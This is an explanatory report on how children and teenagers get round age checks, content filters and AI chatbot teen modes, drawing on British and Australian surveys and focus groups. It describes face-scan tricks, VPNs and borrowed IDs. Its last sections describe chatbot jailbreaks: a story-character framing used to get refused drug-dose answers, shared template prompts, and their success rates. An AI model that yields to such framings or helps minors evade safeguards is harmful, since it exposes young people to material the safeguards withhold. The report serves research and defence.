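# Safeguards for young people that young people try to defeat: age gates, filters and AI chatbots

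## Why this security problem is unusual

Adults build age gates, content filters and teen modes for AI chatbots to keep children and teenagers away from online material that may hurt them, such as pornography, social media feeds designed to hold their attention, or chatbot tips for extreme dieting. Governments now rely heavily on these safeguards. Britain requires age checks on pornography sites, and since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Many of these young people want access anyway, and some try to get around the safeguards.

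Suppose a 14-year-old girl in Australia opens Snapchat and finds a notice telling her to verify her age or lose her account. The check is for her benefit, but her friends are on the app, so she asks one of them how he passed it. He tells her to do the face scan in the dark, look serious and suck in her cheeks. The notice and the advice are real. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups with fifteen people aged 12 to 16, held in the first weeks of the Australian law. A 14-year-old boy described passing Snapchat's scan this way. A 16-year-old boy had scanned his own face for his little sister, and a 12-year-old girl knew of someone who had passed by wearing a Santa beard.

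### When the attacker is also the asset

Security engineers usually start from three roles: an asset, such as the money in a vault, a defender who wants to keep it safe, and an attacker who wants to take or damage it. Much ordinary security practice depends on these roles being separate. A bank can bar a burglar from the building, the police can arrest him, and the bank doesn't have to consider his welfare when it chooses a lock. If he gets in, he gains at the bank's expense, so the bank has a strong reason to notice.

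When a girl tries to get past an age check, she is the attacker, and the asset being protected is her own wellbeing. She is the *protected user*, the person a safeguard is meant to keep from harm. She is attempting *circumvention*, which means getting access that the safeguard is meant to deny, by defeating a check or going round it.

Excluding a young person from a service may not protect her. A bank is protected when it keeps a burglar out, but a 14-year-old who is turned away from one service may move to another with weaker safeguards or none, which is called *displacement*. None of the fifteen focus group participants reported moving to a substitute app, and one said there was no other version of TikTok to move to, so displacement probably depends on how replaceable the service is. Harsh punishment makes even less sense than exclusion, because it would harm the person the safeguard is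 meant to protect.

The attacker is the young person the safeguard is meant to protect, so a successful attack hurts her if the adults who built the safeguard judged the danger correctly. If they didn't, she may come to no harm at all, as when a girl fools a face scan to talk to her classmates. Either way, nobody reports the failure, because she is pleased with the result, so the defender tends to learn of failures late and from surveys. She can also lose other protections, because a service that has accepted her as an adult will go on treating her as one and never switch on any default protections it has for teenagers.

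A young person trying to get past a safeguard also has plenty of time and help. One 13-year-old in the focus groups had made a spare account in case she lost her first, and when the ban came she didn't bother to repair the old one. Others had learned methods at school or from their feeds, such as holding a YouTube video of someone else's face scan up to the camera. Help may also come from a *proxy adult*, an adult or older friend who passes a check on a young person's behalf. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that the adult doesn't have to be a parent. If the service stores nothing and checks again at each visit, the helper has to be there every time, but a pass stored on a phone or in an account can last for months. Stronger cryptography does little about this, because the stored pass is genuine but describes the wrong person.

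Sometimes the person who helps a girl get past a safeguard is her mother, who may think the rule is wrong for her daughter. A bank would call her an insider threat, but a mother has a legitimate say in whether the rule should apply to her daughter.

However, young people are more open to persuasion than most attackers, which helps the defender. One girl in the same focus groups had not tried the face check because she did not know whether her parents would let her. Another, aged 13, had not tried it partly because she doubted that she looked old enough and partly because she supposed the rules were there for a reason.

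### Kinds of safeguard and ways round them

Lueks and colleagues say that keeping harmful material from minors requires classifying users, classifying content, and having a mechanism to match the two. *Age assurance* is the classification of users, and includes any method of finding out how old someone is, from a typed birth date to an identity document.

| Method | What it relies on | A way round it |
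|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user's own word, such as a typed birth date | Type a different date |
| Age verification | An official document, or a body such as a bank that has already identified the user | Use a parent's ID |
| Facial age estimation | Software that guesses age from a photo or video of a face, without identifying the person | Have an older brother do the scan |
| Age inference | A guess from how an account behaves over time | Keep opening new accounts, so that none builds up a history |
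| Parental control | Settings that a parent puts on the child's device | Press the parent to turn them off |

Lueks and colleagues leave self-declaration out of their analysis because it doesn't identify anyone by technical means. The table includes it because it is where many young people practise getting around age checks. Several participants in the Australian focus groups had already lied about their age to get past the older rule that barred under-13s from most platforms, and when the new checks arrived they tried lying again first.

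Facial age estimation can be wrong by several years, and it is least accurate for teenagers and young adults, the group for whom accuracy matters most. A service can therefore set a *challenge age*, a pass mark above the legal age, so that fewer minors pass by mistake. If the legal limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, a 17-year-old has to look eight years older than she is to pass. But adults who look under 25 must then prove their age in some other way.

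A user can also avoid the check altogether with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country so that the user appears to be somewhere with no age-check law. Lueks and colleagues note that visiting a pornography site through a VPN is much easier than moving a Google or Apple account to another jurisdiction.

A *content filter* is software that classifies material, or requests for it, and blocks or hides anything in a forbidden category. Developers of AI chatbots also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. A teen mode tightens these limits for accounts that the company believes belong to minors. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or framing a request that gets the model to give what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a teenager whose question about drug doses was refused might ask again on behalf of a character in a short story.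 She can therefore try to get around a chatbot's safeguards either by passing for an adult or by disguising her request.

Designers have responded in broadly three ways. A *detection-based* design identifies minors or risky requests and then blocks or restricts them, as Snapchat's face scan does. A *friction-based* design leaves access possible but makes it slower, harder or more expensive. For instance, Google and Bing have agreed to explore with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ways to make pornography sites without age checks harder to find, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). If they rank such sites lower in search results, a determined 15-year-old can still type in the address, but fewer young people will come across the sites by accident. A *trust-based* design depends on the young person's cooperation, or on a relationship with a parent or other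 adult. One example is a phone set up so that a child who wants a restricted app has to ask a parent, who may well say yes. These categories overlap, and the same parental-control software is closer to detection when it silently blocks an app and closer to trust when it prompts a conversation.

### Copy protection and gambling self-exclusion

Copy protection is probably the most familiar security measure that its own users try to defeat. A film company sells a film with software that prevents copying, and the buyer can then work on breaking it at home, with as much time as she wants and a forum of people who have already done it. Age gates share that weakness, since once someone finds a way around them, anyone who hears of it can use it. But copy protection is meant to protect the seller. A pirated copy costs the company money and doesn't harm the buyer, so the company can treat her as an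 opponent without qualms. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 even made it unlawful, with some exceptions, to break copy protection.

Gambling self-exclusion is a closer parallel in terms of who gets hurt. An adult who fears a relapse can join a register such as Britain's Gamstop, and licensed gambling sites then refuse to serve her for a set period. If she later tries to open an account under altered details, she is both attacker and asset, like the girl with the face scan. Unlike the girl, though, she chose the block, so a site that turns her away is enforcing her own earlier decision.

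A 14-year-old can complain that she never agreed to the age limit. Australia's online safety regulator talked to children about how to apply the limit, but consulting them is not the same as getting their consent. She breaks no promise when she gets round the check, so the adults who imposed it have to justify it on grounds other than her consent, chiefly that it is good for her. That gets harder to show as she gets older and her own judgement deserves more weight.

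Minors can also find it hard to comply honestly. Some may have no identity document, since German law, for example, requires one only from the age of 16. Britain plans a social media limit at 16, and Ofcom notes that credit card checks will not work for users of 16 and 17, who would be entitled to accounts. A 16-year-old who cannot easily prove her age might well use an older cousin's face to get something the law allows her. Under EU data protection law, a child below an age that each member state sets between 13 and 16 needs a parent's agreement before a service can rely on consent to use her data. A firm that checks ages may therefore have to know a user's age before it knows whose permission to seek. Lueks and colleagues call this a vicious circle that has not yet been solved.

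Some young people would accept restrictions, though. One 12-year-old in the Australian focus groups thought a ban could work because "if it banned everyone then you wouldn't be left out". This resembles self-exclusion on the condition that all her friends sign up too. Others expected the rule to bother younger children less, since they would have no account to lose. If they are right, some of the resistance is specific to the generation that had access and then lost it.

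### Who carries the legal duty

British and Australian law both put the duty on the service. Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, a site that carries pornography must ensure that under-18s "are not normally able to encounter" it, and a button marked "I am over 18" does not count. Many services hire outside firms to run their checks, but Ofcom still holds the service responsible for whether the checks work. The UK's planned social media restriction for under-16s, which may come into force in 2027, also puts the duty on the service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK’s under-16 social media ban*, reported that many adults will have to verify their age as well.

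In Australia, platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. Courts can fine companies that fail to do so up to A$54.6 million, according to *Social media age restrictions*, a page by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Neither under-16s who hold accounts nor their parents or carers face penalties. The Australian Government also expects platforms to act against circumvention on their own initiative. In November 2026, Parliament added a broader Digital Duty of Care Act, which sets minimum safety standards for online services including games, apps and AI chatbots (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*).

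The European Union imposes no general duty to check ages, but under the European Commission's guidelines for platforms, a method that minors can easily bypass counts as ineffective. The test depends on the capabilities of the minors in question, so it has to account for what a 14-year-old and her friends can manage together.

These laws are meant to protect children, so they don't punish a child who gets around them. They can deter only the service, which has mixed motives. Unlike a bank that is robbed, a platform gains from the breach, because a child who gets past its age check becomes a user. Fines have to outweigh that gain. In the focus groups, a 12-year-old thought the platforms did "the bare minimum to make it sound like they're trying", and a 15-year-old boy put this down to fear of losing customers. These are guesses about motive, although many under-16s did keep or regain their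 accounts. The same boy thought that once a platform had put in a face check, anyone who got round it was responsible, not the platform. He is partly right under Australian law, since a platform that has taken reasonable steps is not liable for every child who gets past them, but the blame does not then pass to the child.

### Whether "adversary" is the right word

Security engineers would call the girl an adversary, but there is a serious case against the word. It seems to assume that the rule is right and that any change that makes it harder to evade is progress. Nansen and colleagues describe children as "rights-bearing agents" who work around systems that seem to them unjust or out of step with their lives. They compare these children to the phone phreaks of the 1960s, who learned to make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone down the line, and who mostly did it for fun and convenience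 rather than as organised protest.

Children have rights to privacy, to information and to take part in life online, as well as a right to protection, and these rights can conflict. Lueks and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ young people who seek support without wanting their parents to know. Parental controls are among the hardest safeguards to get round, which is a problem for these young people. Age inference is hard to fool because it draws on an account's whole history, but that also makes it a form of surveillance. Regulators at least accept the principle that children have these rights. eSafety, for example, published a statement of commitment to children's rights alongside its guidance to platforms.

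The focus groups are weak evidence about why young people in general circumvent age checks, since they drew on fifteen volunteers recruited through school newsletters. The argument from rights does not depend on them, and it seems right that a safeguard can be too strong as well as too weak. But giving up the security vocabulary also has a drawback, because an engineer who thinks of children only as beneficiaries will test a face scan on people who sit still in good light and will not think to test it on a child wearing a Santa beard.

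"Adversary" here therefore means anyone trying to get past a particular safeguard, whatever their reasons and whether or not they are right. If they get through, the safeguard has failed, whether or not they come to any harm.

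## How many young people get round safeguards, and how

British surveys published in 2026 put the share of young people who get round age checks at between 5% and 39%. Much of that gap comes from combining four different behaviours. A child may use a service that never checks her age, or pass a weak check, such as a tick box or a typed birth date, by giving a false answer. She may also defeat a strong check, such as a face scan or a demand for an identity document, or give up on a service with safeguards and go to another. These distinctions matter when deciding what to fix. False birth dates are a reason to replace that question with a stronger check, while success in fooling face scans casts doubt on the stronger checks themselves.

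### The government's survey

The largest source is *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT hired the polling company BMG Research to survey 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels between 18 and 29 May 2026, ten months after services came under a duty to keep children away from the most harmful material. A nationally representative sample made up 2,029 of the children. BMG added 270 recent VPN users so that it could analyse them as a group, then weighted the results so that this group counted only in proportion to its real size. A parent normally answered first and then handed over the device, though BMG surveyed 217 of the 785 participants aged 16 and 17 directly.

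Thirty-nine per cent of the children said they had got round an age check at least once. Another 14% had tried and failed, and 43% had never tried. The share who had succeeded was 28% among 11- and 12-year-olds and 43% among 13- to 15-year-olds, and it was no higher among 16- and 17-year-olds.

The figure of 53% appears twice in these results with different meanings, so it is easy to misquote. In the first case, 53% of the children had tried to get past a check, whether or not they succeeded. Separately, 53% said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game to avoid a check, 37% because it had no check and 34% because the check would be easy to get around. Of the children who picked a service because it had no check, more than half wanted online games and 21% wanted adult content. DSIT concedes that some may have been thinking of sites that don't need an age check.

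The term "age check" covered everything from a tick box to a face scan, and children had mostly encountered the simple kind. Services had asked 57% of them to tick a box and 56% to give a date of birth. Only 45% had encountered any of the stronger methods, which BMG listed as facial age estimation, government ID, payment cards and third-party identity apps.

When BMG asked how they had done it, 24% of all children said they had pretended to be someone old enough. Ten per cent had used "settings or tools" that made them appear to be in another country, and 8% had found some other way. Of those who pretended, 45% gave a false date of birth, 11% used a parent's or relative's identification, 5% used someone else's, and 6% used altered images or a disguise. That is roughly 11% of all children for false birth dates, 4% for borrowed identification and between 1% and 2% for altered images or disguises.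 The details of how children pretended appear to come from a follow-up question that invited them to describe their method if they felt comfortable doing so, and many preferred not to.

DSIT concludes that most of the circumvention children reported was against self-declaration. That is very likely right, but it is an inference, because the published results don't show which check a child got past each time. Among the children who had succeeded, 40% (about 16% of all children) had never met a strong check. The other 60% had met at least one, so at most about 23% of all children could have beaten a strong check. The real figure must be well below that, because a child who has met a face scan on one site may only ever have lied about their birthday on another.

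The children's aims varied with the method. Those who pretended to be older mostly wanted social media they were too young for (41%) or online games (34%), and 20% wanted adult content. Among those who changed their apparent location, 35% wanted adult content, but 23% wanted educational or informational material. Most users of each method found it easy.

About half (51%) of the children who had got round a check said they had seen something harmful afterwards. It's hard to say how much of this the checks would have prevented. Among children who had got round a check and had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months, 35% had seen it only after getting round a check, but 45% had also seen it without getting round anything.

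### Moustaches and the missing third

A few weeks before the government's survey came out, newspapers and websites reported that a third of British children were bypassing age checks. The figure came from *The Online Safety Act*, a report published in May 2026 by Internet Matters, an independent not-for-profit organisation that advises families on life online. It surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents between 15 September and 1 October 2025. Thirty-two per cent of the children said they had got round an age check in the previous two months. Children under 13 were only slightly less likely to say so than older children (29% against 35%).

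The two months began roughly when the new duties took effect, although Internet Matters warns that some children may have been remembering things they did earlier. The most common method was again a false birth date, which 13% of all the children had given. Nine per cent had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device, 7% a VPN and 6% someone else's ID, while 3% had used a random photo to pass a face check. These add up to more than 32%, so some children had used several methods. Of those who met an age check, 34% chose not to complete it, some because it was too much effort and some because it made them realise the material was for older people.

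The survey's list of ways to bypass age checks did not include drawing on a moustache. Stories of children doing so came from seven focus groups held in February 2026, with 23 children and 21 parents in total. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face, and that the check had then put his age at 15, which is still too young for a pornography site. *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks* (Farrant, 2026), a Euronews article, merged the two sources by reporting that a third of children had bypassed checks, some of them by drawing on fake moustaches. The summary on Internet Matters' own website also puts the 32% and the facial hair in one sentence.

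The companies that sell age checks were unhappy with the coverage, and their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), published a reply. Its members lose customers if lawmakers decide that age checks don't work, and gain them if regulators make services replace weak checks with better ones. AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that most of the 32% has nothing to do with the quality of its members' technology. It describes a false birth date as "the absence of" age assurance rather than a failure of it, and borrowed logins and devices as collusion, like an adult buying age-restricted goods for a minor. AVPA also contacted Internet Matters about the face tricks, and Internet Matters confirmed that the moustache examples came only from the focus groups.

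The association is right about birth dates and was right to check the claim about moustaches. Its claim that parents collude is less well supported. The survey question did not distinguish between borrowing with permission and without, and a boy who uses his sister's tablet may not have asked her. Some parents do help, but the published figures don't show how many of the borrowed logins belonged to parents.

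AVPA also leaves out the 6% who used someone else's ID and the 3% who used a random photo, and both figures count against the kind of check its members sell. It says that credible liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, should not be fooled by a drawn moustache or a cartoon character. Such a test ought to catch the cartoon, but it is less clear why it would catch the moustache, since the boy wearing it is a live person. Even if every fooled scan came from a good product installed poorly, children would still encounter the poorly installed version.

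### Sorting the figures

The table groups both surveys' results under the four headings. Each percentage is a share of all the children surveyed, and one child can be counted in several rows.

| What happened | Government survey (ages 11 to 17, ever) | Not-for-profit's survey (ages 9 to 16, past two months) |
|---|---|---|
| The service made no check on this child | 19% had never come across an age check | 9% used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device |
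| The child passed a weak check | About 11% gave a false date of birth | 13% gave a false date of birth |
| The child defeated or avoided a strong check | 10% appeared to be abroad, about 4% used borrowed identification, 1% to 2% used altered images or a disguise | 7% used a VPN, 6% someone else's ID, 3% a random photo |
| The child went elsewhere | 37% chose a service with no check, 34% one with an easy check | No figure |

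Borrowed logins belong in the top row because a service that has already accepted an account does not check the age of the child now using it. The figures in this row are probably too low in both surveys. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) gives figures from a separate Internet Matters survey in April and May 2026, in which 33% of children aged 9 to 12 used TikTok, 24% Snapchat and 23% Instagram, all of which have a minimum age of 13. Some of these children will have entered a false date of birth. Others may have an account that a parent opened for them, or one so old that they have forgotten how they got it, and these children could honestly answer that they have never got round anything.

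Weak checks also account for more than the 11% in the government column. The 8% of children who chose "another way" were given false birth dates as one example of it, and a further 5% got through by a method that wasn't listed. Some of that 5% may just have ticked a box to confirm their age.

The 10% who used location tools to appear to be abroad are the hardest to classify. They didn't move to a different service, and they didn't deceive a check, because they were never shown one. They are in the row for strong checks on the assumption that nobody would bother to change their apparent country to escape a tick box. If that is true of all of them, and if no child used two methods, up to about 15% of 11- to 17-year-olds have at some time defeated or avoided a strong check. Without the location tools, the figure is about 5%.

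Neither figure includes children who pass a check by accident. A 12-year-old boy in the Internet Matters focus groups had shown his face to Roblox, a gaming platform that limits chat by age group, which estimated his age as 15. He had not tried to trick it, but he was now "chatting with people older than me when I shouldn't be". A survey of how many children say they have got round a check will not count him.

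Going elsewhere is the most common of the four in the government survey, but also the vaguest, because a child who picks a game for its lack of an age check may never have wanted one that had a check. Ofcom has better evidence in its *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report*, for which it tracked what children did online instead of asking them. Eight per cent of online 8- to 14-year-olds visited a pornography service. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 7% visited at least one that had an age check, and 4% visited only such services, where they spent little time.

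By subtraction, about 3% visited both sites with age checks and sites without them, and about 1% visited only sites without them. The 3% could be children who were turned away at one site and tried another, but children clicking through search results would produce the same pattern. Ofcom takes the evidence to mean that age checks work on the individual sites that use them properly but not yet across the system, because users move to sites without them. That seems a fair reading, provided the 3% isn't treated as a count of children whom age checks have driven elsewhere.

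### Why Ofcom says circumvention "appears low"

In the government's survey, published on 14 July 2026, 39% of children had got round an age check. Ofcom reported the next day, on the opening page of its own report, that "circumvention appears low". Its main evidence is that 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round a strong check in the past 12 months. Sixteen per cent said they knew how to get round one.

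The type of check explains most of the difference. The regulator's question gave card details, photo ID and face scans as examples, while the government's figure also includes tick boxes and typed birth dates. Counting only borrowed identification and disguises in the government survey also gives about 5%. The match is partly luck, since the two surveys covered different ages and periods, but it suggests that both figures refer to the same group of teenagers.

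The period a survey covers also affects its results. BMG asked whether children had *ever* succeeded, so the government's 39% includes a 17-year-old who typed a false birth date when she was 10. A count of the past 12 months would leave her out. The period matters less for strong checks, because British children seldom met them before July 2025. Across 32 services that Ofcom examined, users completed about 3 million age checks in the first half of 2025 and over 69 million in the second. Most opportunities to beat a strong check therefore fell within the year before BMG's survey.

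Five per cent is low as a share of all teenagers, but only about half of them had met a strong check. According to DSIT, 47% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 49% of 16- and 17-year-olds had. Combining the two surveys gives a rough estimate that about one in ten teenagers who had met a strong check had got round one within the year. That is much better than a tick box, but it is a concern for a country that plans to extend age checks to social media. If twice as many teenagers met strong checks, the share of all teenagers who get round them could double even if the rate stayed the same.

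Both surveys also rely on young people to admit getting round safeguards. Ofcom says its 5% may be too low because children may not want to tell a researcher. Later in the report, it says it does not yet have reliable evidence, from large enough samples, to determine the scale of circumvention. This is more cautious than the statement on the opening page, and probably the better one to quote.

Some press coverage dropped the qualifications. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reported that only 5% of children had "bypassed age gates", without mentioning that the question was about strong ones. Readers could wrongly conclude from the Euronews story alone that a third of children can fool a face scan, or from this one alone that hardly anyone lies about their birthday.

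### What children will tell a survey

Children have good reason to under-report getting round safeguards. In both of the large surveys, a parent answered first and then handed the device to the child. A 13-year-old whose mother is still sitting beside her may say she has never got round a safeguard even if she has.

One result in the government survey suggests that such worries affect the answers. BMG first asked the children whether they had ever used a VPN. Later, after stressing that nobody else would see their individual answers, it asked about tools that change a user's apparent country. Four per cent of all children said they had used such tools to get past an age check but had not mentioned using a VPN earlier. They make up about two-fifths of all those who reported getting past an age check this way. DSIT thinks the promise of confidentiality may explain the difference. Some of these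 children may instead have changed a region setting on their phone, which is not a VPN.

The question was ambiguous because BMG wrote "settings or tools" instead of "VPN" to avoid showing children a workaround they hadn't thought of. Children mostly learn these methods from friends, but a questionnaire that spelled them out would have taught them to some of the 2,299 participants too. In the follow-up, 60% of those who described their tool said it was a VPN and 17% said they had changed a region setting.

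The way a survey finds and questions its participants can change the result far more than this. Ofcom reports that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had ever used a VPN in February 2026. BMG put the figure at 31% three months later. The share who have ever used a VPN can't have fallen that far in three months. Ofcom's survey was about VPNs and pornography, according to its data page, *Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs* (2026), while most of BMG's participants of that age received the questionnaire from a parent. Either of these might matter, but neither obviously accounts for a gap of 46 percentage points, so it would be unwise to treat any single figure for teenagers' VPN use as settled.

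Children can also overstate how often they get round safeguards. A boy might boast, or count the time his father logged in for him. Parents' answers are only a partial check. In the government survey, a quarter of parents said their child had got round an age check, compared with 39% of children who said they had, and a fifth of parents didn't know. The children weren't necessarily exaggerating, since some parents may not have found out.

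Tracking what children do online avoids these problems but creates others. The tracking behind the pornography figures recorded which sites children visited and for how long, but not whether they looked at any pornography there. A few children can also dominate the totals. One child accounted for more than half of the time that children in the study spent on pornography sites, and Ofcom excluded that child from the averages and examined the case separately.

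## How workarounds spread among friends and online

Most young people who get round an age check have learned how from somebody else. DSIT asked 823 children who had done it where they found out, and only 21% said they had worked it out alone. An age check therefore has to withstand everything that a group of friends, or a whole school, can find out together, which is much harder than withstanding one child at a time. The people who run the check also have to close each gap before too many people hear of it.

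### Who children learn from

DSIT gives two figures for learning workarounds from other children. Its summary gives 50% for "friends their age", while the main text gives 59% for "friends or others their own age". Both are probably percentages of the same group of children, because the summary and the main text give the same figures for those who worked one out alone (21%) and those who learned from a parent (10%). DSIT doesn't explain the difference, but the wording suggests that the 59% also includes children who named only other people their age, such as classmates. If so, 50% is the figure to quote for friends and 59% the figure for peers in general.

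Children could name more than one source. A quarter named someone in the family, and 18% named online videos. In homes with four or more children, 23% had learned from a brother or sister. Circumvention was also more common in the largest households, at 54% of children compared with 35% in single-child homes. That fits the idea that older children teach younger ones, although large families differ in other ways too, such as how closely parents can watch each child.

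Children who wanted adult content were more likely than others to have learned workarounds from older friends (26%), online videos (28%) or social media posts and forums (25%). Only 14% had worked it out alone. Some may not want to ask classmates about pornography, and sites that carry it are more likely to have a strong age check, which a beginner can't get past by entering a false birthday.

Who helps children set up a VPN also varies with whether their parents use one. Among children who had help, 53% got it from a parent. In homes where no parent reported using a VPN, friends were the most common helpers, at 48%, and 5% of the children who had help got it from someone online they didn't know.

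### Testing and retelling

Nansen and colleagues held the University of Melbourne focus groups between December 2025 and February 2026, with two to four children talking for up to an hour in each. The children said they had picked up methods at school, from their feeds, through online searches and by rumour. One 15-year-old boy had come across the facial-hair trick twice, through a friend who had done it and through people online. He thought the software takes anyone with facial hair for an adult. That theory may well be wrong, but it is easy to remember and suggests other things to try, which may be how the trick went from a drawn moustache to a Santa beard.

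Much of what the children passed on was second-hand. In the published quotations about fooling face scans, only two participants describe something they did themselves. The rest describe what "some people" do, or what worked for "someone". People probably retell few of the failures, so a child who has heard of five methods may not know how often any of them works.

The platforms made it even harder to judge whether a workaround had worked. A 15-year-old boy said that everyone he knew who had lost a Snapchat account got it back after about three days. A 13-year-old girl lost hers and was able to log in again when she tried about a week later. If either of them had tried a workaround in the meantime, they would probably have thought it had restored the account. Children may therefore believe in some methods that do nothing, and keep recommending them.

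Nansen and colleagues note that the children often laughed as they told these stories. Funny stories are more fun to repeat than instructions, so the tricks people talk about most may not be the ones they use most. The participants had little need for VPNs, for example, because they had found easier ways in, such as opening a new account with a false age.

These conversations are better evidence of how children retell a workaround than of how widely the retelling spreads. The participants were middle-class city children who spoke in front of one another, which can encourage both boasting and silence. The researchers also did not follow any one method from child to child.

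### When a method goes public

Methods that spread online are easier to trace. When the chat platform Discord was testing face scans in April 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (2025) that there would be videos of people beating them with disguises. One such video later showed a TikTok user passing Roblox's face check in make-up, and it had 854,000 views by the time the website Daily Dot wrote about it.

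Britain began enforcing its new rules on a Friday in July 2025. That morning, according to Tom Warren, an editor at the technology site The Verge, a gamer posted a way to pass face scans with a video game character, and others used it all weekend. Gizmodo then reported that The Verge and the magazine PC Gamer had both tried the method and found that it worked. Within days of the rules taking effect, journalists had given a far larger audience the kind of confirmation that a school rumour almost never has. Companies could also learn from the coverage what to fix.

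Someone may then turn a workaround into software. In February 2026 Discord announced that it would put users worldwide on teen settings by default, which meant that more adults would have to prove their age. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reported that within days someone had released free software that, according to its creator, could pass the check with a computer-generated man in place of the user's face. People who hear a tip still have to carry it out themselves, which perhaps takes some skill. Software can do most of that work, so people with no skill or patience can use the method too.

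Discord bought its age check from k-ID, which also supplied Gorilla Tag, a virtual reality game with a young audience. Children had already said they were passing the game's check with pictures of other people, according to 404 Media's *Kids Say They're Using Photos of Trump and Markiplier*. When several services share a supplier, a workaround for one may work on the others, but the supplier may also be able to fix them all together.

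### One discovery is enough

Sharing can greatly increase the number of pupils who get past a check. Suppose each pupil has a 2% chance of finding a method alone, independent of the others. The chance that all *n* pupils fail is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 45% in a class of 30 and 98% in a year group of 200. If nobody shares, an average of four pupils in the year group will get past the check. If whoever finds a method tells everyone, the average is about 196.

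A company that tested this check on children one at a time would find that 98% of them failed to beat it, but almost every year group of that size would contain someone who could. Making the check harder helps less than one might expect. Halving each pupil's chance of beating it to 1% would lower the chance that someone in the year group could beat it only to 87%. To bring that down to 10%, each pupil's chance would have to fall to about 1 in 1,900.

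Real pupils' chances are not independent, because friends tend to try the same things and all pupils face the same check, which may or may not have a flaw. If half of all checks have a flaw that 4% of pupils would find, and the other half have none, the average pupil's chance is still 2%, but a year group of 200 finds a method only about half the time. Differences between pupils raise the group's chance, because one enthusiast who is sure to find any flaw is enough, even if the other 199 would never look.

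The calculation also assumes that methods have to start inside the school, but a pupil may see one on TikTok. It further assumes that everyone who hears of a method uses it. However, 43% of children in DSIT's survey had never tried to get round an age check, and some of them must have had friends who knew how.

### The race with the fix

The damage a workaround does depends on how fast it spreads and how soon someone blocks it. If 10 people use a workaround at first and the number doubles every three days, 10 × 2^(t/3) people will be using it after *t* days. The table compares this with a workaround that spreads half as fast.

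| Day of the fix | Users if the number doubles every 3 days | Users if it doubles every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80 | 28 |
| 15 | 320 | 57 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 320 |

If the number of people using a method doubles every three days, a fix on day 9 limits it to 80 users, while a fix on day 30 allows it to reach 10,240. Slowing the spread can achieve as much as speeding up the fix. If the number doubled every six days instead, a fix on day 30 would limit the method to as many users as a fix on day 15 would at the faster rate.

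No method keeps doubling its users for long. In a school of 1,000 pupils, it would run out of new users by about day 20 and would have to reach another school to keep spreading. A popular video, by contrast, can reach hundreds of thousands of people from a single source, although most viewers will never try the method it shows.

The date of the fix also depends on the number of users. Ten children in one school leave little trace, so the company may not notice the method until it is popular. The doubling model also leaves out what happens after the fix. Some users will find a new method, and those who already got through may keep their access.

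A fix can block one trick or a whole family of them. Nansen and colleagues describe how the phone phreaks of the 1960s published technical details in newsletters and shared tips, such as using a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to make the right tone. Blocking one whistle would have achieved little. Phreaking declined in the 1980s, when phone companies moved their control signals off the lines that carried callers' voices, so callers could no longer imitate the signals with sound. A face check that learns to reject one video game character similarly blocks only one trick.

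### How AI jailbreaks circulate

Jailbreaks for AI chatbots are easier to pass on than tricks with make-up because they are text that anyone can copy exactly. The best record of how they gain and lose popularity comes from 2023, when chatbots were new and a public website called JailbreakChat collected them. Piet, Chow and colleagues reconstructed the site's history from 188 archived copies in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Users uploaded prompts, and other users voted them up or down depending on whether they worked. The site listed the most popular first, so newcomers could immediately see what had worked for others.

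Piet and colleagues studied 76 prompts from the site, all templates into which users could insert any forbidden request. Different templates dominated at different times. To estimate what people would have used each day, the researchers assumed that novices chose the prompt with the most votes and experienced users chose the one rising fastest. They combined the result with prompts from other forums and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own classifications, it missed an average of 0.3% and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Retraining worked because new prompts mostly resembled old ones, and the researchers warn that the detector could still miss a truly new kind of jailbreak.

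The study also suggests why developers can be slow to respond. Retraining a leading chatbot is expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, according to Piet and colleagues. A separate content filter is much cheaper to update.

More recent work offers more evidence on whether shared prompts succeed than on how long they last. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. They tried each one in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts produced harmful material, and the models refused 53%. Most of the rest drew a partial or ambiguous answer. Success rates ranged from 0.6% on the most resistant model to 4.1% on the least. Even a low success rate matters in a forum or a year group, because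 once one person shares a prompt that works, others can reuse it with better odds.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would have shown how quickly the prompts stop working, but they published only the first round. *JailMeter* (2026) comes closer to a comparison over time, covering 11 published jailbreak methods and 12 models. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models in the same family, but larger models were sometimes more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following elaborate instructions. However, methods from research papers may not lose effectiveness in the same way as prompts from a forum. *Blind Compliance* (2026) notes that jailbreaks circulate widely in the communities that make them but have been little studied elsewhere. There is still no good estimate of how long a shared prompt keeps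 working on a current chatbot.

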